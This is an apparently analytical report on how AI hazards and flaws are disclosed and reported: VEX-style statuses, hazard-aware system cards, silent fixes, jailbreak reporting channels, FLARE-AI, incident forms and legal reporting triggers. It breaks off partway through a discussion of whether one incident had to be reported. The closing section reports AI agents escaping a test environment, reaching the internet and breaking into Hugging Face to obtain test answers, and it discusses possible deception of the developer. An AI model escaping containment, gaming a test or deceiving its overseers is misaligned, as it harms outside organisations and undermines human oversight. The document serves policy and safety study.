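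The classification is fairly consistent but has errors. In a check of 100 articles, 86.7% of the extracted statements were faithful to the source. Two people independently labelled 300 entries and chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of them, although their agreement on individual labels was good (a kappa of 0.76). The software's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. But the people and the software all worked only from the subcategories' names, without definitions, so they may have made the same mistakes.

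In one error, the software labelled the entry about the Norwegian man as a restriction because the article also mentioned that Apple had suspended an unrelated news summary tool in the UK. The label would have misled someone looking for evidence that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT.

The taxonomy is useful for finding cases where a company restricted a product or paid compensation. To find out what worked, someone would have to follow those cases for months and record whether the fault returned. The team proposes such a study.

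### Recording which products are still affected

One model may be part of hundreds of products, so fixing one product may not help users of the others. In software security, suppliers publish whether a flaw affects each product, and whether it has been fixed there, in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). For one flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, CIRCL's *VEX records* list 57 products as fixed, 50 as not affected and one as under investigation.

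*Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, requires each VEX statement to give one status for one vulnerability in one or more named products. There is no default status, so readers cannot assume an unlisted product is safe. The supplier or a third party may write the statement, and each reader decides whether to trust it.

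HEX, the format that Sidhpurwala and colleagues sketched for AI hazards, would use the same four statuses. In the invented examples below, several products use a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

| HEX status | What VEX requires for the matching status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | A statement of what users should do | A clinic's chatbot gives the advice, so the clinic should switch off medical answers |
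| Unaffected | A reason | A hotel uses the model only to sort booking emails |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | A pharmacy's chatbot uses a retrained version |
| Under investigation | No final status yet | The maker of a fitness app is still testing it |

HEX would also record where the hazard entered the model, such as a particular stage of training. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want users to learn how a hazard affected them so that they can correct past decisions. For example, a clinic that had to contact patients who received bad advice before the repair would need the dates as well as the current status.

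Besides "guardrails in place" and "tuned out", the paper suggests "model use not approved" as a justification for a status. This presumably means the hazard arises only in a use the developer has not approved, although people may still use the model that way.

HEX's "guardrails in place" is looser than its equivalent in CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), which gives five standard reasons for calling a product "not affected". One is that the product has built-in protections that completely block every known method of exploitation and that users cannot switch off. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous answers would not qualify, but under HEX a supplier could cite it to call a product unaffected.

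HEX should probably classify such a product as "affected" and describe the filter as a partial remedy. If only complete protection counted as a fix, almost every chatbot might stay "affected" forever, and the label wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Adding the measured failure rate, the test used and its date to the record could make that comparison possible. "Tuned out" needs the same details, because no number of clean answers can prove that a behaviour is completely gone.

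### The health chatbot, from detection to version 1.3

The Hazard-Aware System Card is a proposed document that developers would update throughout a product's life. It would describe how the system works and what it is for, list known hazards with the safeguards against each, and record which hazards the developer has fixed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate it with their invented health chatbot, which gives dangerous advice when users mention celebrity wellness trends. Monitoring shows a sudden rise in complaints and negative ratings, and an internal review finds the cause. The company gives the hazard a number, then tests and releases the more sensitive filter and the new instruction. On 23 July 2025 it publishes version 1.3 of the card. The new entry lists the parts of the card that changed: the hazard log, the description of the filter and the chatbot's instructions.

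The version history also includes the first release in February and version 1.2 in June. For version 1.2, the company adjusted the model's settings to make it faster and recorded that this affected no safety components. A clinic whose chatbot began giving bad advice in June would therefore know what had changed that month. It might reasonably doubt the claim about safety, because changing the settings can alter a model's answers even if the filters stay the same.

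The example gives no test results, and its link to the incident report works only inside the company. A clinic would learn that the filter had become more sensitive but not how many dangerous answers still got through. The card is supposed to include each hazard's probability, so giving that figure before and after the repair would largely solve this.

Red Hat has published real cards, including one for Ask Red Hat that lists "security flaws and safety hazards" the company fixed during 2025. The entry for RHSECAI-2025-0006, dated November 2025, reads "Upgrade Granite Guardian to 3.3 model", referring to the filter. The entry describes the repair but not the hazard, so another company could not tell whether its own product had the same problem. The entry numbers also skip from 0003 to 0005 without explanation.

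By June 2026 Red Hat listed seven such cards. Red Hat's *Introducing AI system cards* says that a card includes a link to the safety and security issues the company has fixed, with dates, but the cards vary. Red Hat's *AI System Card* for OpenShift Lightspeed, an assistant for people who run cloud software, has a link to general security advisories in place of the Ask Red Hat card's table of fixes. The same part of Red Hat's *AI System Card* for RHEL Lightspeed, a command-line assistant, mentions only security testing before release. These products may have had no safety hazards to report, but a reader cannot tell that from a missing table. An entry such as "none known as of June 2026" would be more informative.

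### Silent fixes

A silent fix is a repair that the developer makes without telling anyone. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list silent fixes among the industry's problems, along with handling reports poorly and discouraging people who report problems, but give no figures for how common silent fixes are. Silent fixes are easy with hosted chatbots because the developer can change the system overnight without users having to install anything.

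A silent fix protects the product's own users, and it may be the quickest way to do so. The harm from keeping it silent falls mostly on other people. Suppose the invented health company had repaired its chatbot without publishing anything. A rival whose chatbot gave the same dangerous advice would have had to discover the celebrity trick independently, perhaps after a patient was hurt. A company that had built a service on an older copy of the model would not know it needed the new filter. Patients who had already followed the advice would get no warning.

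Silent fixes also make faults harder to catch when they return. If a later version of the chatbot gave the dangerous advice again, outside testers would not know to look for it. The person who first reported the problem might find that it had stopped and conclude they had been mistaken. The developer could prevent this by confirming the report privately, but only a public notice would reach the rival.

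### Hazard logs

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use hazard logs to track dangers they need to control. Feakins and colleagues explain that engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they make harm less likely or less severe, and record what they did. A tracking system linked to the log may assign actions for each hazard whose risk is still unacceptable. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

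In Britain the usual standard is that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The risk owner may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company can then close an entry in the log without claiming that the danger is gone. By that standard, the celebrity filter would reduce a risk, but the hazard would stay in the log.

Large AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some of the same material in system cards, which describe dangerous behaviours, tests and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues consider the field well placed in some ways to keep hazard logs. But a typical system card describes one release, while a hazard log tracks a danger from design until the product is retired. In 2025 Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that few cards recorded failures in use and later repairs. Most were PDFs or web pages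 with differing headings, which made them hard to compare. To find out whether a hazard in last year's model is gone, a reader would have to search the new card for a similar test, which the company may have changed.

The companies may keep fuller logs internally. Aircraft makers do not publish everything either, but they must satisfy regulators who know what a good log should contain. Feakins and colleagues note that advanced AI still lacks the kind of established standards that engineers in other industries use to derive their safety requirements.

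The Hazard-Aware System Card would bring AI closer to this practice, but it scores only the probability of harm, whereas safety engineers combine probability with severity. The card omits severity because the developer may not know where customers will use the system. That is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but the maker of a health chatbot knows that bad advice could kill someone and should include severity too.

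### Objections to publishing repairs

Publicly disclosing hazards could help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that critics once said the same of open-source software, but that openness led people to find more flaws and fix them faster. They propose publishing a general description of the hazard and the design of the safeguards, while sharing exact prompts and filter thresholds only with trusted parties.

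This is a good compromise, but the comparison with software is imperfect. A software patch closes the hole for everyone who installs it, so the details soon lose most of their value to attackers. If a developer has only added a filter, the model underneath still has the weakness. Even the title of the invented hazard, "Model safety bypass via social/pop-culture framing", would help an attacker get started. A developer could reasonably delay such an entry until it had tested the repair and warned others who use the model. This objection matters little for the missing crisis banner, since nobody gains by attacking it.

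Keeping exact prompts private also prevents outsiders from checking the fix. An independent tester with access to the prompts could publish the failure rate without revealing them.

Another objection is that the cards take too much work to maintain. The paper proposes generating them automatically from the records that developers already keep when they build and release a system. Software could also block a release if a known hazard had no recorded remedy or if someone had reverted to an older filter. Automation can copy version numbers and test results, but it is less suited to deciding whether two complaints describe the same hazard or to explaining the hazard to a clinic. The brief entries on Red Hat's own card suggest that someone still has to write a proper description. A small developer could start by recording the hazard, the affected versions, the change and the latest test result.

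Companies also worry that competitors will learn from their cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues reply that the basic design of these models is widely known and that much training data comes from public sources. They accept that companies may protect unusual data sets, and would let them disclose more in stages. Their reply is convincing for hazard records, which need not reveal training data or weights. A rival that copied a remedy for dangerous medical advice would make its own model safer for patients.

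Embarrassment and lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents to documenting hazards. The paper acknowledges that people might take a documented hazard as proof of negligence, but its reply addresses attackers, not liability. A company that lists 20 hazards may also look worse than a careless rival that lists none. Large customers could change this by refusing to buy systems without a repair history, and legal duties to report failures could make silence riskier.

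## How reporting channels and forms differ, and attempts to connect them

The people who notice AI hazards often work outside the company that can fix them. Suppose a researcher finds that wording a question a certain way makes chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give dangerous medical advice. Each company has its own forms and its own rules about what people may report. The researcher may also want to report the flaw to a security organisation and a public database, because other companies' models could have it too.

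*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an announcement from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, described major barriers that stop researchers from reporting flaws and called for a central organisation to sort reports and coordinate the response. Longpre and colleagues later studied the barriers in detail by comparing 12 reporting systems. Between June and August 2025, they also showed early versions of a new system, FLARE-AI, to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The others came from incident databases, security organisations, companies that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and similar groups, mostly in North America and Europe.

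### Twelve ways to report a flaw

The table shows what each system accepts and how much it requires from the person reporting. The last column shows how many of nearly 30 kinds of information, such as the date or the steps to reproduce the flaw, each form covers.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | 11 |
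| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | 11 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents already reported elsewhere | 9 | 10 | 9 |
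| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities, all incidents | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| AIAAIC | Hazards, vulnerabilities, all incidents | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| OECD framework | Hazards, vulnerabilities, all incidents | 7 | 29 | 21 |

CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps software companies and researchers coordinate fixes for vulnerabilities. 0DIN is a bug bounty programme for AI.

The forms range from seven to 53 fields, but longer forms do not always collect more kinds of information. The OECD framework covers more kinds than MITRE ATLAS with just over half as many fields, and OpenAI's seven-field security form covers more than AIAAIC's ten-field form.

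Only three of the 12 systems (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's) let people report anonymously. Nine have a way to make reports public, and eight have a process for sharing them with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

Five of the 12 systems accept reports of hazards, and none of those five is run by an AI developer. The researcher with the medical flaw could probably still use OpenAI's content form, which is meant for answers that break the company's policies. Anthropic's and Google's forms in the survey are for security vulnerabilities, so the researcher would have to argue that the flaw counts as a vulnerability or look for another place to report it.

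Even if every recipient accepted the report, submitting it to each one would take a long time. The forms of OpenAI (for content), Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC, AVID and the AI Incident Database have between 45 and 49 required fields in total, many of which are for the same facts. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

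A completed report form may still leave out what the developer needs most. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, where the user was, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but leave these details to open-ended text, if they cover them at all. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms have a field for whether the flaw is already public, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to fix first.

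### How much of the problem is vocabulary

Longpre and colleagues identify five challenges from the survey and the consultations. They do not sort the challenges by cause, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Challenge | Example | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot find the right channel | Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms | Poor publicity |
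| Unclear scope and incompatible taxonomies | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its rewards programme | Vocabulary, and companies' choices about what to accept |
| Forms collect different information and miss important details | Most forms have no separate field for the model's version | Lack of common fields, and reporters' limited time |
| Recipients rarely pass reports on | A developer keeps a report that also concerns its rivals | Competition and secrecy, and lack of a common file format |
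| Little guidance on material that is illegal to possess | Only one of the 12 systems explains what to do about child sexual abuse material | Law |

Differences in vocabulary are therefore the main cause of one challenge and contribute to another. Common terms would make it easier to compare forms and convert reports between them, but would not help researchers learn that a form exists or give companies a reason to help their rivals.

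Disagreement over terms can affect where a report of a jailbreak goes. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates "security vulnerabilities" from "behavioral flaws". A security vulnerability must be reproducible and clearly undesirable, offer attackers real help in causing harm soon, and have a feasible technical fix. Transluce puts jailbreaks that work across many topics in this category, and tells the developer before it publishes them. It classes most other problems with models' behaviour as behavioural flaws. At a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, McGregor of the AI Incident Database suggested that it is a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it is not supposed to answer. Yet OpenAI's policy for numbering vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks.

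Agreeing on a term would settle which form to use only if companies wanted the reports. A company that wanted jailbreak reports could accept them under any name, so companies that exclude them may do so more because of workload or publicity than because of confusion about definitions.

### Secrecy and unanswered reports

In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, an AI developer now called SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. The email went to the address that the company's bounty programme gives for problems with its models, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, use this case to argue that reporting channels for jailbreaks are failing. Better definitions would not obviously have helped, because the report went to the right place and the company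 had said what the address was for.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement prevents them from revealing a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. It is unclear whether participants may tell a second company that its model has the same weakness.

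This is less open than a reader would expect from the survey's figures. Longpre and colleagues credit Anthropic with routes for both public disclosure and sharing, but they examined its general vulnerability form, not the weapons programme. A researcher who read only the survey could wrongly assume that the same rules apply to every flaw in Anthropic's models.

Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks of its model Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on Anthropic after the US government reportedly cut off access to the model over an alleged jailbreak. That is plausible, but safety may also be a reason. A software company can patch a security hole before an attacker uses it, whereas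 information about making a weapon stays dangerous after a developer has repaired its model.

Companies also grade reports themselves, often using unpublished criteria. They have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. With a common scale, outsiders could tell when two companies rate the same flaw differently, but only if they can see the ratings.

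The fear of lawsuits that deters companies from documenting hazards may also discourage them from acknowledging reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a possible reason for the silence they describe, but do not show that it explains xAI's silence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so the two have first-hand experience, though mostly of jailbreaks. They say that even FAR.AI cannot be sure a developer will act on what it finds.

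Developers have one private way to warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has brokered an agreement that lets members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the group to publish how much members use the agreement. Without those figures, the researcher who found the medical flaw could not safely assume that telling one member would alert the others.

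### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is a free website that produces one report for many recipients. It accepts every kind of flaw in any company's general-purpose AI system, so people do not have to decide in advance whether they have found a "vulnerability" or a "hazard". They start with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

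If the answer to the last question is yes, the site directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because even sending evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine the type of report, presumably as follows:

| | Someone could misuse it | No likely misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

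The site then shows only the questions that fit the type. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. For example, it includes questions about attackers' methods for someone reporting a jailbreak, but not for someone reporting the missing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health.

The opening questions are simple, but reporters could still answer them differently. One might call the medical flaw a hazard because ordinary patients could trigger it by accident, while another might call it a vulnerability because a seller of fake cures could exploit it. The paper's own sample report describes an independent researcher who extracted confidential details of a model's design during testing, and it records that harm has already occurred. That is defensible if losing trade secrets counts as harm, but others might record the same test as a vulnerability.

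The site saves each completed report in a machine-readable format, with a label on each piece of information. A program can then rearrange the report for CERT/CC, AVID or another recipient. FLARE-AI takes its categories of harm from AIAAIC and its categories of flaw from OWASP, a software security organisation, but anyone who runs a copy can substitute others. This is a practical way to handle competing taxonomies, as long as the report contains the facts that each recipient needs. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to ask follow-up questions.

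FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report's contents. If the researcher names models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the site selects those three companies along with any suitable security organisations and databases. The researcher can change the selection, or download the report and send it privately. By default the site keeps no copy, which protects researchers and avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

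FLARE-AI's choice not to keep reports also limits what it can do about tracking. The sample report's unique identifier refers to the report rather than the flaw, so two people who reported the same medical flaw would produce two identifiers. Without stored reports, the site cannot easily alert them to the duplication. A recipient would have to match the reports and give the flaw a common number.

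### From prototype to working service

Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions of their reporting form to report flaws they had already found. The researchers had trouble with ambiguous terms and wanted an "unknown" option for facts they could not supply. The team fixed these and other problems. For example, it replaced a question about "real-world" incidents with one about whether harm had already happened, and changed "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original label seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

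Those sessions could show whether people understood the form, but the paper has no results on whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and leaves both questions to future research. Zhu and colleagues gave no usage figures when they released the site on 1 July 2026, and no later evaluation appears to have been published. They described the site as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, with other connections still being built. The researcher could therefore select a dozen recipients and still have to send most of the copies by hand.

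Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes an important connection to CERT/CC. Staff there can review a report, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and arrange for those companies to be told before the public. They can also issue a CVE number. This addresses the researcher's main problem, because no single developer will check across companies as CERT/CC can.

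However, CERT/CC's experience is in security. It could coordinate a fix for a jailbreak or a leak of private data, but bad medical advice that involves no attacker would not normally get a CVE number. FLARE-AI can deliver a report about such a hazard, but this does not guarantee that anyone will coordinate the response.

Like FLARE-AI, the Linux Foundation's SAFE platform is an attempt to pool information. The foundation, which supports open-source software projects, introduced SAFE in August 2026 for exchanging reports of AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). If SAFE and FLARE-AI can read each other's records, a report to one could help users of both. Otherwise, researchers and developers will have another separate system to check.

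### What incident forms are for

FLARE-AI mainly sends flaw reports to people who can fix the flaws, and it does not produce the forms that regulators require. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates two purposes that a report can serve. Information sharing is a continuous exchange that helps everyone learn and prevent harm, while incident reporting formally notifies an authority of an event that meets set criteria. Much of the variation between incident forms comes from which of these purposes their designers had in mind.

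The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft template for formal notices from companies to national authorities. It has fields for the authority's name, the authority's reference number for the incident, and whether the report is initial, follow-up or final. An authority can therefore open a case before anyone knows the cause and add to it later.

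The template has four date fields: when the company submitted the report, when the incident happened, when someone detected it, and when the company realised it had to report it. Suppose a hospital's AI tool marks an urgent scan as routine on 2 March and the patient comes to harm. The hospital detects the error on 12 March. The tool's maker concludes on 26 March that the law requires a report and files one on 30 March.

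| Interval | Days | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to detection | 10 | Poor monitoring, or harm that took time to appear |
| Detection to recognising the duty to report | 14 | Slow communication, investigation, unclear definitions or reluctance |
| Recognition to filing | 4 | Paperwork |

Timings of this kind could help test whether unclear definitions cause delay. If authorities published them, researchers could see whether the 14-day stage became shorter after the rules became clearer. They would still have to work out whether companies were confused or reluctant to report, perhaps by interviewing them. The dates would show how long a company took to report an incident, but not necessarily how long it took to repair the tool.

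In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) designed the OECD's form for a much wider group of people. Anyone may report, and countries can use the framework for voluntary or compulsory schemes. They collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls, then kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

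Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation behind it are optional. A patient's family could therefore report the misread scan without knowing which tool the hospital used.

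Making the product's name optional lets people with little information file a report, but a complete report may then not identify the product. If two hospitals reported harm from the same tool and neither named it, nobody could connect the reports. Perset and colleagues let countries make more fields mandatory. A sensible compromise would be to require the product's name from companies and hospitals but not from patients.

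The OECD framework also lets reporters describe causes by choosing one or more ways in which the system was involved, such as direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act or human error. For the scan, a reporter could select "direct cause" because the tool ranked it wrongly and "overreliance" because a doctor accepted the ranking. Optional fields cover faults in the training data or the model, which an outsider would seldom know about.

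In 2025 CSET, the policy research centre at Georgetown, published a proposal by Dixon and Frase for what compulsory reports should contain. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, reports would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. The proposal includes near misses as well as incidents. The emphasis on technical data and context suits reports from companies, which can examine what happened inside their systems.

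Sidhu and colleagues write that investigators may need to know, for example, how people used the system, what actions it took, whether anyone had changed its permissions, and who approved its safeguards. For the misread scan, the hospital could supply some of this information and the tool's maker could supply more, but the patient's family could supply almost none. Requiring everyone to supply all of CSET's components would therefore exclude many people who experience harm.

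The forms also describe impact differently. The Commission's template covers only harm that meets the EU AI Act's threshold for a serious incident, whereas the OECD's severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster". If the hospital had caught the misread scan before anyone was harmed, the OECD framework could still record it as a hazard, and CSET's proposal would cover it as a near miss. An authority that received only reports of serious incidents would probably learn nothing from the misreading.

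The Commission published another template in November 2025 for the most powerful general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It covers both the incident and the company's response. The Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. This may reassure companies that worry about lawsuits, but it would not stop someone who obtained a report from using its facts as evidence.

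### Where the OECD framework is in use

Perset and colleagues warned that aligning national reporting schemes after countries had built them would be costly. By 2026 the OECD's framework had some influence, but there is little sign that it is widely used. Longpre and colleagues, who consulted the OECD's material in July 2025, report that the Netherlands uses it to share information internally.

The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible". But the two forms differ on basic matters such as dates. Some difference is unavoidable because an authority has to check whether a company met a deadline, which doesn't matter for a patient's voluntary report. The forms could still use the same fields and categories for the product, the harm and the people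 affected, so that someone could combine the records later.

The OECD also planned to let people submit incidents to its public monitor, which would test the framework in practice. In a January 2026 conference presentation, the OECD (2026) still described the monitor as tracking incidents and hazards reported in the mainstream media.

An entry from that July shows the limits of relying on news. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that gives the date, the places affected, the error messages and the number of complaints (more than 250). It does not give the cause, which OpenAI would have been best placed to explain and could have reported directly.

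### Easy reporting and useful reports

People who report flaws want a short form, while the people who receive the reports want enough detail to act. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that too many required fields would discourage reporting, but developers wanted information about versions, locations and individual conversations. This conflict would remain even if everyone used the same terms.

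Making reports easier to send can increase the work of checking them faster than it increases the number of valid ones. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports a month, 50 of them valid, and each report takes 20 minutes to check. If a shorter form raises the total to 3,000, with 75 valid, the developer spends about 1,000 hours a month on checking instead of 333, and finds 25 more valid reports.

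| | Reports | Valid reports | Checking time | Time per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long form | 1,000 | 50 | 333 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Short form | 3,000 | 75 | 1,000 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Short form with better-organised reports | 3,000 | 75 | 500 hours | 6.7 hours |

The short form produces 25 more valid reports, but the developer spends nearly 27 extra hours checking for each of them. That could still be worthwhile if one of them revealed a danger to patients. In the last row, better organisation halves the checking time to ten minutes, so the developer gets the extra reports without spending more time on each valid one. FLARE-AI is an attempt to do this by asking fewer irrelevant questions and putting the answers in a standard order.

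Too many reports can overwhelm a reporting channel. AI tools have made it much easier to write plausible reports of software bugs, and *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how the volume of these reports is overloading security teams. GitHub, the code-sharing site, responded by splitting its bounty programme into a public and a private scheme, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Both cases concern software bugs, but someone could generate reports of bad chatbot answers just as easily.

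Sending one report to many recipients could increase the time wasted on worthless reports. If 12 organisations each spent 20 minutes on one, they would waste four hours of staff time in total. Researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues about near-duplicate reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, although it would have to detect when a small change in wording reveals a separate fault.

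It might be better for one coordinator to check each report before passing it on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks by a common standard, tell all affected companies at the same time, and publish how long each company took to fix them. The 12 organisations would then rely on one check instead of each doing their own. The clearing house would need enough staff to avoid delaying reports, and enough independence to publish figures that embarrass the companies funding it.

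Anonymity also affects how short a form can be. A brief report is often enough if the developer can ask questions later, but an anonymous reporter may be impossible to reach. FLARE-AI encourages people to give contact details without requiring them. It would be reasonable to ask anonymous reporters a few more questions, including which version they used, how many times they tried the prompt and how many harmful answers they received.

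## What the law requires to be reported, and the incidents of 2026

Most people who find a flaw in an AI system can choose whether to report it, but companies that develop certain systems must notify an authority when an event meets a legal definition. The EU AI Act's term for such an event is "serious incident", and laws in California, New York and Illinois use "critical safety incident". Both terms cover far fewer events than the definitions researchers and databases use. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into several outside organisations, and lawyers still disagree about whether the best-known case had to be reported.

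### Triggers and deadlines

The EU and Californian deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues, and those for New York and Illinois come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026 on paper, but the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 |
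| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

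Under Article 73, a company must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The number of days allowed is a maximum, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident. These reports go to the national authority where the incident happened, while reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

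Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk start later. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring tools. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Until then, Article 73 probably covers few or no systems. A hiring tool that unfairly rejected women in 2026 would not trigger it, and the maker of a hospital tool that misread a scan might have no duty to report until August 2028. Many older guides give earlier dates because lawmakers did not postpone the high-risk rules until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July.

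The state laws apply to far fewer companies. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains that California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. In October 2025, few companies had publicly said they had passed that threshold. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

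### Which triggers require actual harm

The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm, so it excludes near misses. It covers cases in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

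The three state laws share one definition, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
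4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has been harmed. An earlier version of New York's law tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but lawmakers replaced that threshold with California's definition.

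The states therefore have the kind of shared definition that Sidhpurwala and colleagues found lacking in AI safety. This simplifies compliance, because a company can apply the same test in all three states. But an event that falls outside the definition in one state also falls outside it in the other two. For example, a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone would not trigger a report under the first item in any of them, although the authorities would presumably want to know about the theft.

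### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents responsible were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had put them in a closed environment, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Apparently without being told to, the agents got out of that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

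Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether OpenAI had to report the breach under the state laws. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, which left only the fourth trigger. It has three parts:

- **Deception against the developer.** Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but uncertain, because in July public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
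- **Outside a test designed to bring out the behaviour.** This part was arguably met. The agents were taking a test, but its purpose was to measure their skill at set tasks, not to see whether they would attack a real company.
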